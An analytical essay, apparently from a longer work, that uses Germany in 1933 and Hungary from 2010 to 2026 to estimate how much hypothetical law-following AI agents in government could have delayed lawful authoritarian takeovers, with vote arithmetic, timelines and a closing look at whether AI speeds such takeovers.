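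The best ground for refusing to enforce the Fire Decree was its own preamble, which limited it to defence against Communist acts of violence. On 3 March the Prussian Interior Ministry stretched the decree to cover anyone who supported the Communists' aims, even indirectly. Police and the SA arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten zum Schutz von Volk und Staat*. A law-following agent could have held a Communist it had reason to suspect of planning violence and still refused to arrest a Social Democrat for opposing the government.

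But Hitler had people who would break the law anyway. The SA had more than 400,000 members when he took office, about four times the size of the army. The usual estimate is that about 50,000 SA men and allies became auxiliary police in Prussia. On 1 March the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, told his commanders not to intervene and to show the Nazis benevolent neutrality. The illegal route with loyal people therefore has a low value in the added-cost formula.

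### The arithmetic of the Enabling Act

The Enabling Act let the cabinet pass laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. That made it a constitutional amendment, so under Article 76 two thirds of all Reichstag members had to be present, and two thirds of those present had to vote for it.

The election of 5 March produced 647 deputies. The Nazis had 288 and their nationalist partners 52, which gave the government 340. The Catholic Centre Party had 73, its Bavarian sister party 19, and five small parties 14. The Social Democrats had 120 and the Communists 81.

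No Communist deputies could attend the vote on the Enabling Act on 23 March, because they were all under arrest or in hiding. According to *Otto Wels* (2023), a book by the Social Democrats' parliamentary group, 26 Social Democrats were also in prison or had fled. Of the 538 deputies who voted, 444 voted for the act and 94 against. Schneider found that every Centre deputy but one attended and voted for it.

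The table shows what would have happened if the Centre had voted no and everyone else had voted as they did. In the first two rows, every deputy who isn't excluded attends.

| Who is present | Deputies | Votes needed | Government short by | Votes for the Act without the Centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone elected | 647 | 432 | 92 | 373 | Fails |
| Everyone except the Communists | 566 | 378 | 38 | 373 | Fails |
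| Those who voted on 23 March | 538 | 359 | 19 | 372 | Passes |

*Enabling Act Adopted*, from German History in Documents and Images, puts the government 31 votes short of a two-thirds majority after the Communists were excluded, but Schneider's seat numbers give a shortfall of 38.

With every elected deputy present, the Centre could have blocked the Act easily, since fifteen deputies from any of the parties that supported it would have been enough. With the Communists gone, the Centre could still have blocked it by five votes. Once seven Social Democrats were also absent, the other parties could pass the Act without the Centre. Schneider counts nine Social Democrats already in custody.

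The Centre could not have blocked the Act by itself on 23 March. If it and the Bavarian party had both voted no, the Act would have failed by about six votes. This was realistic because the two parties were close, so the third row may understate the Centre's power. If only the Centre had boycotted the vote, 466 deputies would have remained, more than the 432 required. But if the Social Democrats had walked out with either the Centre or the Bavarian party, too few deputies would have remained for a valid vote.

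The government had anticipated this, and Frick proposed changing the Reichstag's rules so that deputies who were absent without an excuse would count as present. The Reichstag's president, Hermann Göring, would decide which excuses were acceptable. The Reichstag adopted the rule just before it took up the Act, and only the Social Democrats objected. Schneider considers the rule a plain breach of Article 76, though it was never needed.

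The government therefore did use force in place of allies. Arrests and absences cut the number of votes it needed from outside its own ranks from 92 to 19. The cabinet minutes show that on 15 March Frick worked out the required numbers with and without the Communists, and that Göring suggested getting the majority by throwing some Social Democrats out of the chamber.

It is unclear whether the force was necessary to pass the Act. The 444 votes in favor would have been enough even with all 647 deputies present, and the Bundestag, Germany's present parliament, makes a similar point in its account of the vote. But SA men filled the building and threatened deputies before they voted, so nobody knows how many of those votes the government would have won in a free session. With all 647 deputies present, thirteen fewer votes in favor would have defeated the Act.

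### The Reichsrat and the question of legality

The Reichsrat also had to approve the Act by a two-thirds majority, so 23 votes could have blocked it. The Reichsrat met the same evening and let the Act through unanimously, without discussion. By then Nazis or their appointees controlled every state government and told the states' delegates how to vote.

Schneider was the first to point out how much improper votes in the Reichsrat weakened the Act legally. The State Court had held in October 1932 that the national government's commissioners could not cast a state's votes there, because the Reichsrat existed to represent governments independent of the national one. Yet one commissioner controlled the 13 votes of Prussia's government, and another controlled Saxony's seven. Those 20 improper votes were three short of a blocking minority, and Schneider couldn't establish from his documents whether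 there were three more.

An honest Reichsrat might also have delayed the Act without defeating it. Under Article 76, if the Reichsrat objected to an amendment and the Reichstag insisted on it, the Reichsrat had two weeks to demand a referendum, and the president could not publish the amendment in the meantime. Instead, Hindenburg signed the Act on 24 March and it took effect that day, four days after the cabinet approved the draft.

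Jurists have never agreed whether the Act was lawful. Schneider thought its content was legally acceptable by the standards of the time. Gerhard Anschütz, the leading commentator on the constitution, had taught that a two-thirds majority could change anything, including democracy. The strongest objections concern how the Act passed. Schneider was certain that excluding the Communists was illegal, but he believed that jurists in 1933 would still have accepted the vote, since enough deputies took part. A French military tribunal ruled in 1947 that the Reichstag had been unlawfully composed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice left that question open in 1952 and held that a successful revolution had made the Act valid.

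A law-following agent would have had to decide within hours whether the Enabling Act was valid. If it had concluded the Act was void, it could have refused to carry out any of the 218 laws the cabinet passed under the Act in 1933, but if it had followed prevailing legal opinion, it would have carried out all of them.

### Why nobody used the warning

Hitler had given ample warning. In September 1930 he testified before Germany's highest court that the Nazis would win a majority by constitutional means and then reshape the state to fit their ideas. In November 1932, 124 days before the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act, he asked Hindenburg for the chancellorship and said he expected the Reichstag to grant him such an act. An official statement reported this to the public.

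Germans had stopped a coup in March 1920, when rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. The unions called a general strike, senior civil servants refused to work for him, and he gave up within days. The coordination model would predict this, because everyone could see that he had no right to the office.

Hitler had become chancellor legally, and his opponents disagreed about how to respond. The Communists called for a general strike on the day he took office. The Social Democrats and the unions wanted to wait until he broke the constitution. Six million people were out of work, which made strikers easy to replace. The cabinet still feared a strike enough to postpone banning the Communist Party, and the delay left the cabinet's opponents without an obvious moment to act.

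The Fire Decree could have been that moment, but it looked familiar. Raithel and Strenge read the centrist and conservative newspapers from the following days, when they still had some freedom to comment. Several compared the decree to the 1923 state of emergency, which the government had lifted after five months. The *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a leading liberal daily, saw the clause on the states as essentially a warning. Other papers repeated official assurances that the government had no plans to send commissioners to the states.

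The courts offered no quicker remedy. Prussia's ousted ministers challenged the decree of 6 February in the State Court the day after Hindenburg issued it. The court had still not ruled 44 days later, when the Reichsrat considered the Enabling Act, and the ministers dropped the case soon afterwards.

That left the Centre, whose deputies knew what they were voting on. The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff, in *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), compares their decision with the French parliament's vote in July 1940 to give full powers to Marshal Pétain. He finds none of three common explanations sufficient: that the deputies were afraid, that they misjudged the consequences, or that they sympathized with the new rulers. In his account, the risk each deputy ran by resisting depended on how many others would resist, so the deputies, unsure what the others would do, watched one another for signs. Many would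 have gone either way, and once they sensed that the group was giving in, they gave in too. A Politika essay on the same two votes argues that any group facing a serious threat, not only a parliament, can give up its power this way.

The Centre's meeting that afternoon fits this account. After Hitler spoke, the Reichstag adjourned for about three hours. Ludwig Kaas, the party's leader, favoured a yes vote. About a dozen deputies opposed him in a trial vote, among them Brüning and Eugen Bolz, who had until recently headed Württemberg's government. *Das Ergebnis der Abstimmung*, a German teaching text, reports that Bolz then submitted to the majority. The whole group voted yes in the chamber.

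The deputies had also asked for concessions in return. Brüning later wrote that Hitler had promised a letter restoring the civil liberties suspended in February, and that Kaas was falsely told that it had arrived. Schneider thinks Brüning confused the timing but doesn't doubt that negotiations took place.

Other scholars put more weight on bargaining or pressure. The church historian Klaus Scholder argued in 1977 that Kaas traded the Centre Party's votes for the prospect of a treaty between Germany and the Vatican, which was signed in July 1933. Konrad Repgen, a Catholic historian, replied that no evidence from the time showed such a deal. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, emphasizes the Fire Decree, which in his view made it possible for the Reichstag to agree to the Act at all. Schneider doubts that fear decided the vote, because the Social Democrats were under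 at least as much pressure and voted no.

These accounts can be combined. A bargain or a false promise could explain why Kaas chose to support the Act, but only Ermakoff's account explains why the dozen who distrusted Hitler followed Kaas. The same mechanism worked the other way among the Social Democrats, since each of them could be fairly sure that the others would vote no.

In March 1933 the decision depended on a few dozen politicians who had one afternoon to make it, couldn't trust what the government told them and looked to one another for what to do. This is discouraging for anyone who expects legislators to replace soldiers as the people who can refuse to go along with a takeover.

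### What officials did once orders were legal

Hitler said later that he had taken power legally to avoid trouble with the army. Brecht, whom Schneider quotes with approval, believed the tactic worked on the whole state. He thought judges and officials would probably have fought an open coup, but saw no choice except to obey after Hindenburg had appointed Hitler and the Reichstag had passed the Enabling Act. This is the opinion of one former civil servant, but the failure of Kapp's coup in 1920 supports it. Some of those who obeyed did so out of enthusiasm, however. The judges' national association declared its confidence in the new government on 19 March 1933, before the Act passed.

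A purge also makes it harder to tell whether officials who obey an order agree with it. A law of 7 April 1933 allowed the government to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents, the people most likely to refuse an order. Schneider reports that ministries were told to spare members of the Centre Party.

The trial of Marinus van der Lubbe, the Dutch arsonist caught in the burning Reichstag, shows how much legal form could matter to judges. When he set the fire, the maximum penalty was life imprisonment. Hitler wanted him executed, but according to Raithel and Strenge, a legal opinion for the Justice Ministry said that existing law did not allow it, and Hindenburg would not sign another emergency decree to change the penalty. Six days after the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, the cabinet alone passed a law that applied the death penalty retroactively. In December the court in Leipzig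 resisted the government by acquitting his four Communist co-defendants, because there was no good evidence against them, but it applied the new law and sentenced van der Lubbe to death.

Some officials resisted when orders had no legal basis. In the spring of 1933 Josef Hartinger, a prosecutor in Munich, investigated the killing of prisoners at the new concentration camp at Dachau and prepared murder charges against the men responsible. His superiors suppressed the case. In 1940 a judge named Lothar Kreyssig protested against the secret murder of disabled patients, which no statute authorized. When the justice minister told him that Hitler had ordered the killings, Kreyssig answered that the order did not make them legal, and he had to retire.

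Hartinger and Kreyssig behaved much as a law-following agent should. They were rare, and an entire civil service of such agents would have been much harder to overcome. But neither man's argument would have worked against the law of 7 April or the retroactive death penalty. Courts also stopped enforcing limits the law still contained. They let the police use the Fire Decree against church groups and even opponents of vaccination, even though its preamble was about Communist violence. An agent that predicted how the courts would rule would soon have ignored the preamble too.

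### What refusal would have blocked, and for how long

If law-following AI agents had done the work of the police and the ministries in 1933, while the SA remained human, the agents might have refused many of the arrests on the night of the Reichstag fire. About 21 hours later, the Fire Decree would have removed most of their objections, at least to arresting suspected Communists.

Law-following agents' refusal to arrest Social Democrats would have mattered more, because the Centre could have blocked the Act alone if fewer than seven Social Democrats had been missing. Agents at the door would also have admitted any Communist deputy who was still free. But the Centre voted for the Act, so restoring its veto would not have delayed the Act unless the party would have voted differently knowing it had one. Ermakoff's account gives some reason to think it might have, since a few confident opponents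 could have swayed the others.

The Reichsrat offered a better chance of delay. Agents recording its votes could have rejected those cast by commissioners, as the State Court's ruling required. If the states had then been free to object and call for a referendum, the Act would have been delayed by at least two weeks, and probably longer. Meanwhile, the government could have kept ruling by emergency decree, as long as Hindenburg signed.

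After the Act, refusal would have blocked very little. One opportunity to refuse came on day 150, when the nationalist leader Alfred Hugenberg left the cabinet. The Act was to lapse if another government replaced "the present" one, which had been a coalition in which Nazis were a minority of the ministers. An agent could reasonably have decided that the Act expired when Hugenberg left, two weeks before the cabinet banned all other parties. But lawyers generally accepted that the government was the same as long as Hitler led it. The Act also protected the Reichsrat and the rights of the president, but in January 1934 a Reichstag made up of Hitler's followers gave the cabinet power to make new constitutional law. The cabinet then abolished the Reichsrat and merged the presidency with Hitler's office.

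A law-following AI would have had its clearest grounds for refusal on 30 June 1934, 516 days after Hitler became chancellor. Over three days, Hitler had the leaders of the SA and other rivals killed without trial, about 90 people or more. On 3 July the cabinet passed a one-sentence law declaring the killings lawful. Human killers may act on a promise of such a law, but a law-following AI would need the order to be legal when it received it. Hitler would have had to publish the law first, and his victims might have read it in time to flee. But he could still have used the SS, which did most of the killing and did not ask for a law.

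## Hungary since 2010: a takeover with almost nothing for the AI to refuse

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010, so it could rewrite the constitution without arresting anyone or winning over any opponents. Hitler's government, by contrast, had kept deputies out of the Reichstag to be sure of a two-thirds vote. Fidesz made most of its changes in public over about three years. Law-following AI agents in every Hungarian ministry would have had grounds to refuse very little of this, and their best grounds would have come from European Union law, which Fidesz could not amend.

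### How 53 percent of the vote became two thirds of the seats

Hungary's parliament then had 386 members in a single chamber. Voters elected 176 of them in constituencies and 210 from party lists. Fidesz ran with a small Christian Democratic ally, KDNP, and won about 53 percent of the list vote in the first round on 11 April. After the second round on 25 April, it held 90 of the list seats and 173 of the 176 constituencies, according to *Hungary Post-Election Watch* (2010), a report by IRI, an American organization that promotes democracy abroad.

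Fidesz won 263 seats, or 68 percent, five more than it needed for a two-thirds majority (Levy 2010, *The FIDESZ wins the 2/3 majority in the Hungarian Parliament*). If the list vote had decided every seat, Fidesz would have had about 204, which is 54 too few. It got its larger majority from the constituencies, where the largest party could win almost everywhere because its opponents had split between the Socialists, the far-right Jobbik and a new green party. This system dated from 1989, and Fidesz had not designed it.

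Two thirds of the members of parliament could amend the constitution in a single vote, with no second chamber, referendum or waiting period. The president could send a bill back or refer it to the Constitutional Court. But parliament elects the president, and Pál Schmitt, a Fidesz politician, took office in August 2010, which left the court as the only veto player.

One rule in the old constitution required more than two thirds: four fifths of the members had to agree on how parliament would prepare a new constitution. But two thirds were enough to delete that rule, which Fidesz did in 2010, so a law-following agent would have had no ground to object.

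### Seven changes and how long each took

The last column of this table is a reconstruction.

| Change | Introduced | Adopted | Days | Legal basis | Could a law-following agent refuse to apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rules for choosing constitutional judges | After 14 May 2010 | By 5 July 2010 | At most 52 | Constitutional amendment | No |
| Limits on the Constitutional Court | 26 October 2010 | 16 November 2010 | 21 | Constitutional amendment | No |
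| Main media law | 22 November 2010 | 21 December 2010 | 29 | Statute | Only parts that broke EU broadcasting rules |
| New constitution | 14 March 2011 | 18 April 2011 | 35 | The old constitution's two-thirds rule | No |
| Retirement of judges at 62 | 21 October 2011 | 28 November 2011 | 38 | New constitution and statute | Perhaps, under EU law on age discrimination |
| Electoral law | 20 November 2011 | 23 December 2011 | 33 | Statute needing two thirds | No |
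| Fourth Amendment | 8 February 2013 | 11 March 2013 | 31 | Constitutional amendment | Mostly no |

Each of the six changes with exact dates took at most 38 days. Fidesz members of parliament introduced most of the bills themselves, so the government did not have to hold the public consultation required for a ministry's bill. In *Disabling the Constitution* (2012), Miklós Bánkuti, Gábor Halmai and Kim Lane Scheppele count twelve amendments to the old constitution in the government's first year.

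The changes to the constitutional court show how short a delay a refusal might have caused. Until 2010, a committee with one member from each party in parliament nominated constitutional judges, so the opposition had a say. New rules gave the parties committee seats in proportion to their size, which let Fidesz choose judges alone. On 26 October 2010, the court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance pay in the public sector. The same day, Fidesz's parliamentary leader introduced an amendment to stop the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws on most grounds. Three weeks later, parliament passed it and brought the tax back. A law-following agent at the tax office would have stopped collecting the tax in late October and started again in late November. The following May, the court struck down part of the reinstated tax for violating human dignity, one of the few grounds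 it could still use.

In December 2012 the court also annulled a set of transitional rules that parliament had passed alongside the new constitution, because they weren't part of its text. The Fourth Amendment then added many of them to the text and barred the court from reviewing the content of any future amendment. By spring 2013, Fidesz had chosen most of the court's fifteen judges.

The whole programme took much longer than Hitler's 52 days, but that is little evidence of the constitution's power to delay. The new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, after roughly 600 days. Fidesz took ten months to introduce it, then chose a start date 258 days after it passed. A majority that wanted to move faster could have had a new constitution before the end of its first summer.

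### The judges' retirement case

EU law takes precedence over national law, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that ordinary officials, as well as judges, must set aside national rules that conflict with EU law. A law-following agent in Budapest would therefore have had to follow some rules that no Hungarian majority could change. The case of the judges' retirement is the best test of how much those rules would have helped.

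In January 2012, the new law lowered the mandatory retirement age for Hungarian judges from 70 to 62. Judges already over 62 had to leave by 30 June, and those who turned 62 during the year by 31 December. Roughly one judge in ten lost their job, including many court presidents. Tünde Handó, the head of a new judicial office and the wife of a leading Fidesz politician, held most of the power to fill the vacancies.

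The European Commission, which enforces EU law, opened proceedings in January 2012 and sued in June. The Court of Justice used an accelerated procedure and ruled on 6 November that forcing judges, prosecutors and notaries out at 62 was age discrimination. It did not rule on judicial independence. Hungary had said it wanted a uniform retirement age for public servants and a better balance between younger and older lawyers, but the court found the change too abrupt for those aims. It noted that eight age groups would leave in 2012 and only one in 2013, which would do little for the age balance in the long run.

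By then the first group of judges had been gone for 129 days. Hungary's own Constitutional Court had annulled the rule by a narrow majority on 16 July, just over two weeks after that group's deadline, but the ruling did not put anyone back in office. In March 2013 parliament set a new age limit that would fall gradually to 65. Judges could ask to return, but most took compensation. Former court presidents didn't get their posts back if someone else now held them.

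A law-following agent that refused to process the dismissals in June would have turned out to be right. But it would have had to refuse before the legal question was settled. The EU directive permits different treatment by age if a government can justify it, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether Hungary had. An official who is unsure can't ask the Court of Justice, since only a court can refer a question to it. Even if the agent had refused, a handful of loyal clerks could have prepared the papers for a few hundred dismissals in a week.

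Later cases took even longer. Hungary removed its data protection commissioner at the end of 2011, well before his term ended, and the Court of Justice ruled this unlawful in April 2014. In 2017 parliament took only a week to pass a law that made it impossible for Central European University, founded by George Soros, to keep awarding its American degrees in Budapest. The court ruled against Hungary three and a half years later, after the university had moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

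EU law gave the AI no clear ground to refuse most of the seven changes. It barely covered how a country chooses its constitutional judges or draws its constituencies. The Court of Justice did not make clear until 2018 that the EU treaty obliges every member state to keep its courts independent, and by then Fidesz had finished most of its changes to Hungary's courts.

### Where an agent would have had more to refuse

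Corruption might have given the AI more to refuse. When EU governments suspended money for Hungary in 2022, their reasons included systemic irregularities in public procurement. An honest AI agent running tenders under Hungary's own procurement law might have refused to award many contracts to the government's friends. This would have mattered politically, because some of those friends used their wealth to buy newspapers and broadcasters.

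But Fidesz could legalize parts of this as well. In November 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government media outlets donated them to a single foundation. The competition authority would normally have reviewed a merger of that size, but a week later Orbán signed a decree that exempted it by declaring it to be of national strategic importance. A law-following agent at the authority would have opened a review and then closed it within days because of the decree.

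### Six days in March 2020

Hungary also shows unusually precisely how much a voting rule can add. The government declared an emergency on 11 March 2020 because of the coronavirus. Under the constitution, its emergency decrees lapsed after fifteen days unless parliament extended them. On 20 March the government introduced a bill that extended them all in advance for as long as the emergency lasted, with no end date. The bill also let the government suspend statutes by decree and made spreading falsehoods that hampered the response punishable by up to five years in prison.

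The government wanted a vote almost at once, which required four fifths of the members to waive the normal timetable. The waiver failed on 23 March, with 137 votes for and 52 against; it needed 152 of the 189 votes. Fidesz then followed the ordinary timetable, which delayed the bill by about six days, and passed it on 30 March by 137 votes to 53. The president signed it that evening.

Opponents tried to use the six days. Opposition parties offered to support the bill if the government added a time limit, more than 100,000 people signed a petition, and the head of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organization, wrote to Orbán. He did not add the limit. The pandemic ruled out large demonstrations, and none of the objectors could take a vote away from Fidesz. At the invented rate of 0.5 percent a day in the earlier formula, six days would give opponents about a 3 percent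 chance of stopping the bill, and even that looks too high. Parliament ended these powers in June 2020 but made it easier for the government to take similar ones again.

Falling two votes short held Fidesz back far more than those six days did. The party lost its two-thirds majority in a by-election in February 2015. In November 2016 it tried to amend the constitution to block the EU's plan for relocating refugees, but got only 131 of the 133 votes it needed. It passed a similar amendment only after winning back two thirds at the 2018 election.

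### Warnings and consequences

Nobody in Europe could claim not to know what Fidesz was doing. The earliest warnings came from the European Parliament and the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe. The Venice Commission's opinions are not legally binding, as Infostart's *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság* (2026) notes.

| Date | Event | Type | Time since the 2010 parliament first met |
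|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | European Parliament criticizes the media law | Warning | 10 months |
| June 2011 | Venice Commission criticizes the rushed and closed drafting of the constitution | Warning | 13 months |
| January 2012 | European Commission opens proceedings over the judges and other matters | Legal action | 20 months |
| November 2012 | Court of Justice rules on the judges | Consequence | 2 years 6 months |
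| June–July 2013 | Venice Commission and European Parliament criticize the Fourth Amendment | Warning | 3 years 1 month |
| September 2018 | European Parliament starts the Article 7 procedure | Formal warning | 8 years 4 months |
| December 2022 | EU governments suspend €6.3 billion | Consequence | 12 years 7 months |

Article 7 of the EU treaty lets member states suspend the voting rights of a government that seriously and persistently breaches the Union's values. All the other governments must first agree that the breach has occurred, and Poland's Law and Justice government promised to protect Hungary. Daily News Hungary reported in June 2026 that the procedure had remained largely stalled.

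Opponents outside Hungary therefore had plenty of time, but fewer ways to apply pressure, because the EU had no general rule until 2021 for withholding money over breaches of the rule of law. They could still act quickly when they wanted to. In March 2012 the EU's finance ministers voted to suspend €495 million of Hungary's funds because its budget deficit was too large. Hungary changed its budget, and the ministers lifted the suspension in June, before it had taken effect. No one made a comparable threat over the new constitution.

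Party politics explains part of this. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, which valued Fidesz's seats and did not suspend it until 2019. The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen has argued that this protection, together with EU subsidies, helped keep Orbán in power. The rule on withholding money came into force in January 2021, but EU leaders had agreed that the Commission would wait for a court ruling before using it. The Commission announced the case against Hungary in April 2022, two days after Orbán won another election.

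The pressure was also uneven once it came. In December 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion after Hungary passed some judicial reforms, while other procedures still blocked about €6.35 billion (Portfolio, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023). EU leaders were due to meet the next day and needed Orbán not to veto membership talks with Ukraine.

Opponents inside Hungary lacked votes more than they lacked time or will. Tens of thousands protested outside the Budapest opera house on 2 January 2012 while the government celebrated the new constitution inside. But they couldn't shut down parliament, and Fidesz didn't depend on them the way Israel's government depended on its reserve pilots. The next election was more than two years away and would be held under an electoral law that Fidesz had written. International observers found that the ruling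 party had an undue advantage in that 2014 election, citing biased media coverage, restrictive campaign rules and the way Fidesz had passed its many changes to the law (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *Although parliamentary elections in Hungary offered voters a diverse choice*, 2014).

Hungary's case is more troubling than Germany's for defenders of law-following AI, because the government's opponents had years to act and the delay achieved little until enough voters wanted a different government.

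### The election of April 2026

The electoral law of 2011 cut parliament to 199 seats, with 106 constituencies and 93 list seats, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *Hungary Parliamentary Elections, 6 April 2014*. When a candidate wins a constituency with more votes than necessary, the law also counts the surplus for the party's list. Without this bonus for the winner, Fidesz would probably have missed a two-thirds majority in 2014.

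| Election | Winner | Share of list vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz–KDNP | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz–KDNP | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz–KDNP | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz–KDNP | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% |

Fidesz lost the election of 12 April 2026 under its own rules. Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won 53.18 percent of the list vote and 141 seats, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Fidesz and KDNP fell to 52 seats, and the far-right Mi Hazánk won the remaining six. Turnout was about 79 percent, a record. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, calls the result a repeat of 2022 with only the names changed, and warns that the electoral system greatly exaggerates Tisza's support.

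Orbán conceded quickly (Reuters, *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count*, 2026). Magyar had campaigned on recovering the EU's money, so the 2022 sanctions may have contributed to Orbán's defeat. But nobody can separate their effect from the effects of scandals and a weak economy.

The size of Tisza's victory mattered as much as the victory itself, because Fidesz had put many subjects into laws that only two thirds of parliament could change. Pieńkowski (2026), in *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*, puts the number of such laws at around 60. Tisza won eight more seats than it needed for a two-thirds majority. With nine fewer, Magyar would have governed under Orbán's constitution, with Orbán's judges and a hostile president, much as the Polish government that replaced Law and Justice had to do.

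### What the new majority has undone

Magyar became prime minister on 9 May. On 20 May, Tisza introduced a constitutional amendment to limit prime ministers to eight years, counting terms served since 1990, which bars Orbán from returning to the office. Parliament passed it within four weeks. According to LB.ua's *В Угорщині планують обмежити термін повноважень премєра до восьми років* (2026), the draft also allowed the government to close the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán had set up to investigate supposed foreign influence, and to recover state assets from the foundations that controlled almost two dozen universities.

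The amendment that removed President Tamás Sulyok passed even faster than Fidesz's own constitution, which had taken 35 days. Parliament adopted the amendment nine days after the government submitted it, according to the chronology in Infostart's *Így jutott az államfői hivatalig Baka András* (2026).

Sulyok had tried to stop the amendment. In June he asked the Constitutional Court to interpret the rules on amendments, but seven judges withdrew because the case affected them personally, which left too few to hear it. On 18 July he signed the amendment while calling it a shameful abuse of power. The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law. He thought the amendment was wrong but signed it because he could find no legal ground to refuse, as a law-following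 agent would have done in his place.

Fidesz then challenged the amendment in the Constitutional Court and lost on 17 August. The court held that it could review an amendment only for procedural errors. 444's *Minden fideszes beadványt elkaszált az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) points out that Fidesz itself had written that limit into the constitution thirteen years earlier, in the Fourth Amendment.

The new president is András Baka. As president of the Supreme Court in 2011, he criticized the plans for the judiciary, and Fidesz ended his term three and a half years early by replacing the court with a new one. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that this had violated his rights. He has now taken office because a different two-thirds majority ended his predecessor's term early. Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar* quotes his defence of the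 amendment, which is that a working constitutional state could not use such measures but that Orbán had turned Hungary into a captured state. That may be true, but any future majority could make the same argument about Tisza.

By November 2026, the new majority had undone some of Fidesz's changes and kept others:

| What Fidesz had done | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chosen the constitutional judges alone | Five judges out, four of them through a retirement age of 70 |
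| Taken budget laws out of the court's reach | Reversed |
| Barred the court from reviewing the content of amendments | Still in force |
| Moved universities into foundations | Parliament has abolished the foundations |
| Put many subjects into two-thirds laws | Fewer such laws |
| Written the constitution of 2011 | In force, with a new one planned |
| Written the electoral law | In force, with a replacement planned |

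Pro TV's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reports a reduction in the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority. This may prove to be one of the more important changes, because it lets later governments correct mistakes without winning a landslide. The electoral law is the bigger test, because the current system heavily favours Tisza. Topky's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?* reports that a senior Tisza politician said the party would pass a more proportional system within about two years, to make it less likely that any single party wins two thirds of the seats.

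The EU has rewarded the changes. In October its governments released €4.2 billion of the €6.3 billion they had suspended in 2022, after Hungary said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation (Xinhua, *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026). Hungary had permanently lost most of the rest when spending deadlines passed. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for another €10 billion, including stronger judicial independence and membership of the European Public Prosecutor's Office (Gândul, *Comisia Europeană a aprobat deblocarea celor 10 miliarde de euro din PNRR*). In September the EU was still blocking about €2 billion more over asylum, child protection law and academic freedom (Antena 3, *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*).

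Fidesz made some changes that no parliament can reverse. The youngest judges forced to retire in 2012 were 62 and are now about 76, past even the old limit of 70. Central European University has spent years building a campus in Vienna. The *Journal of Democracy* essay *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (2026) lists captured institutions, an empty treasury and a hollowed-out state among the obstacles, and adds that people have abandoned democratic habits. Magyar could remove the most hostile top officials, but he can't replace the thousands of judges and civil servants appointed since 2010 without carrying out a purge of his own.

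His methods have already drawn objections. Fidesz has gone to the European Court of Human Rights over a new amendment that bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again, according to Infostart's *A Fidesz a bíróságra ment a parlamenti képviselők mandátumának időkorlátja miatt* (2026). The amendment excludes many of Fidesz's leading politicians, and the Venice Commission sent a delegation in October to examine it.

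### The people who made it reversible

Orbán was defeated sixteen years after his 2010 victory, in the fourth election Fidesz had faced since then. Like Law and Justice in Poland, Fidesz never made itself impossible to vote out. A lawful takeover can therefore stay reversible for a long time, provided the leader must keep holding elections that someone else can win and officials count the votes honestly.

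Fidesz may also have stopped short by choice. The constitution bars general elections during a declared state of war or state of emergency, and two thirds of parliament can declare either. Fidesz had those votes until it lost the election. Declaring either without a real threat would have been an abuse, and law-following agents preparing the election might have refused to stop. But they would have had to decide for themselves, against parliament's vote, that no threat existed.

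People in Hungary did several things that the law would not have required of an AI agent. Magyar had moved in Fidesz circles and had been married to Orbán's justice minister, but he broke with the party in February 2024, after the public learned that the president had pardoned a man who helped cover up child abuse. The pardon was legal, so a law-following agent would have processed it and kept the file confidential. People objected because they found the pardon disgusting, and Magyar, a well-connected insider, told them that much of what they suspected about the system was true.

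Law-following agents would still have had one clear advantage over loyal ones on the day power changed hands. Agents loyal to Orbán could have deleted files, stalled payments or leaked the new government's plans. Law-following agents would have refused to do this and started working for Magyar on the afternoon parliament elected him.

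## Whether AI shortens the time left to resist

Hitler and Orbán both relied on people to draft their laws, enforce them and fill vacant posts. If AI does much of that work, a lawful takeover could move faster, and its opponents would lose some of the delay that defenders of law-following AI count on. How much they lose depends on which parts of a takeover AI can speed up.

### Where the time goes

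A leader who legalizes a takeover has to prepare the measures, enact them, carry them out and make them hard to reverse. These stages can take very different amounts of time. Fidesz passed Hungary's 2011 constitution in 35 days, but preparing it, waiting for it to take effect and filling the court that would interpret it each took far longer.

| Stage | What takes the time now | What AI could change | Evidence so far |
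|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Research, drafting, internal bargaining | Faster drafting, a search for legal weaknesses | Legislators already draft with AI; the search for weaknesses is conjecture |
| Enacting | Votes, waiting periods, bargaining | More votes, through persuasion | Experiments on the public's policy views |
| Carrying out | Too few staff, training, reluctance | Compliance on the first day, at any scale | Technical proposals; the rest is conjecture |
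| Making it hard to reverse | Judges' terms, elections | Less dependence on citizens' work and taxes | Conjecture |

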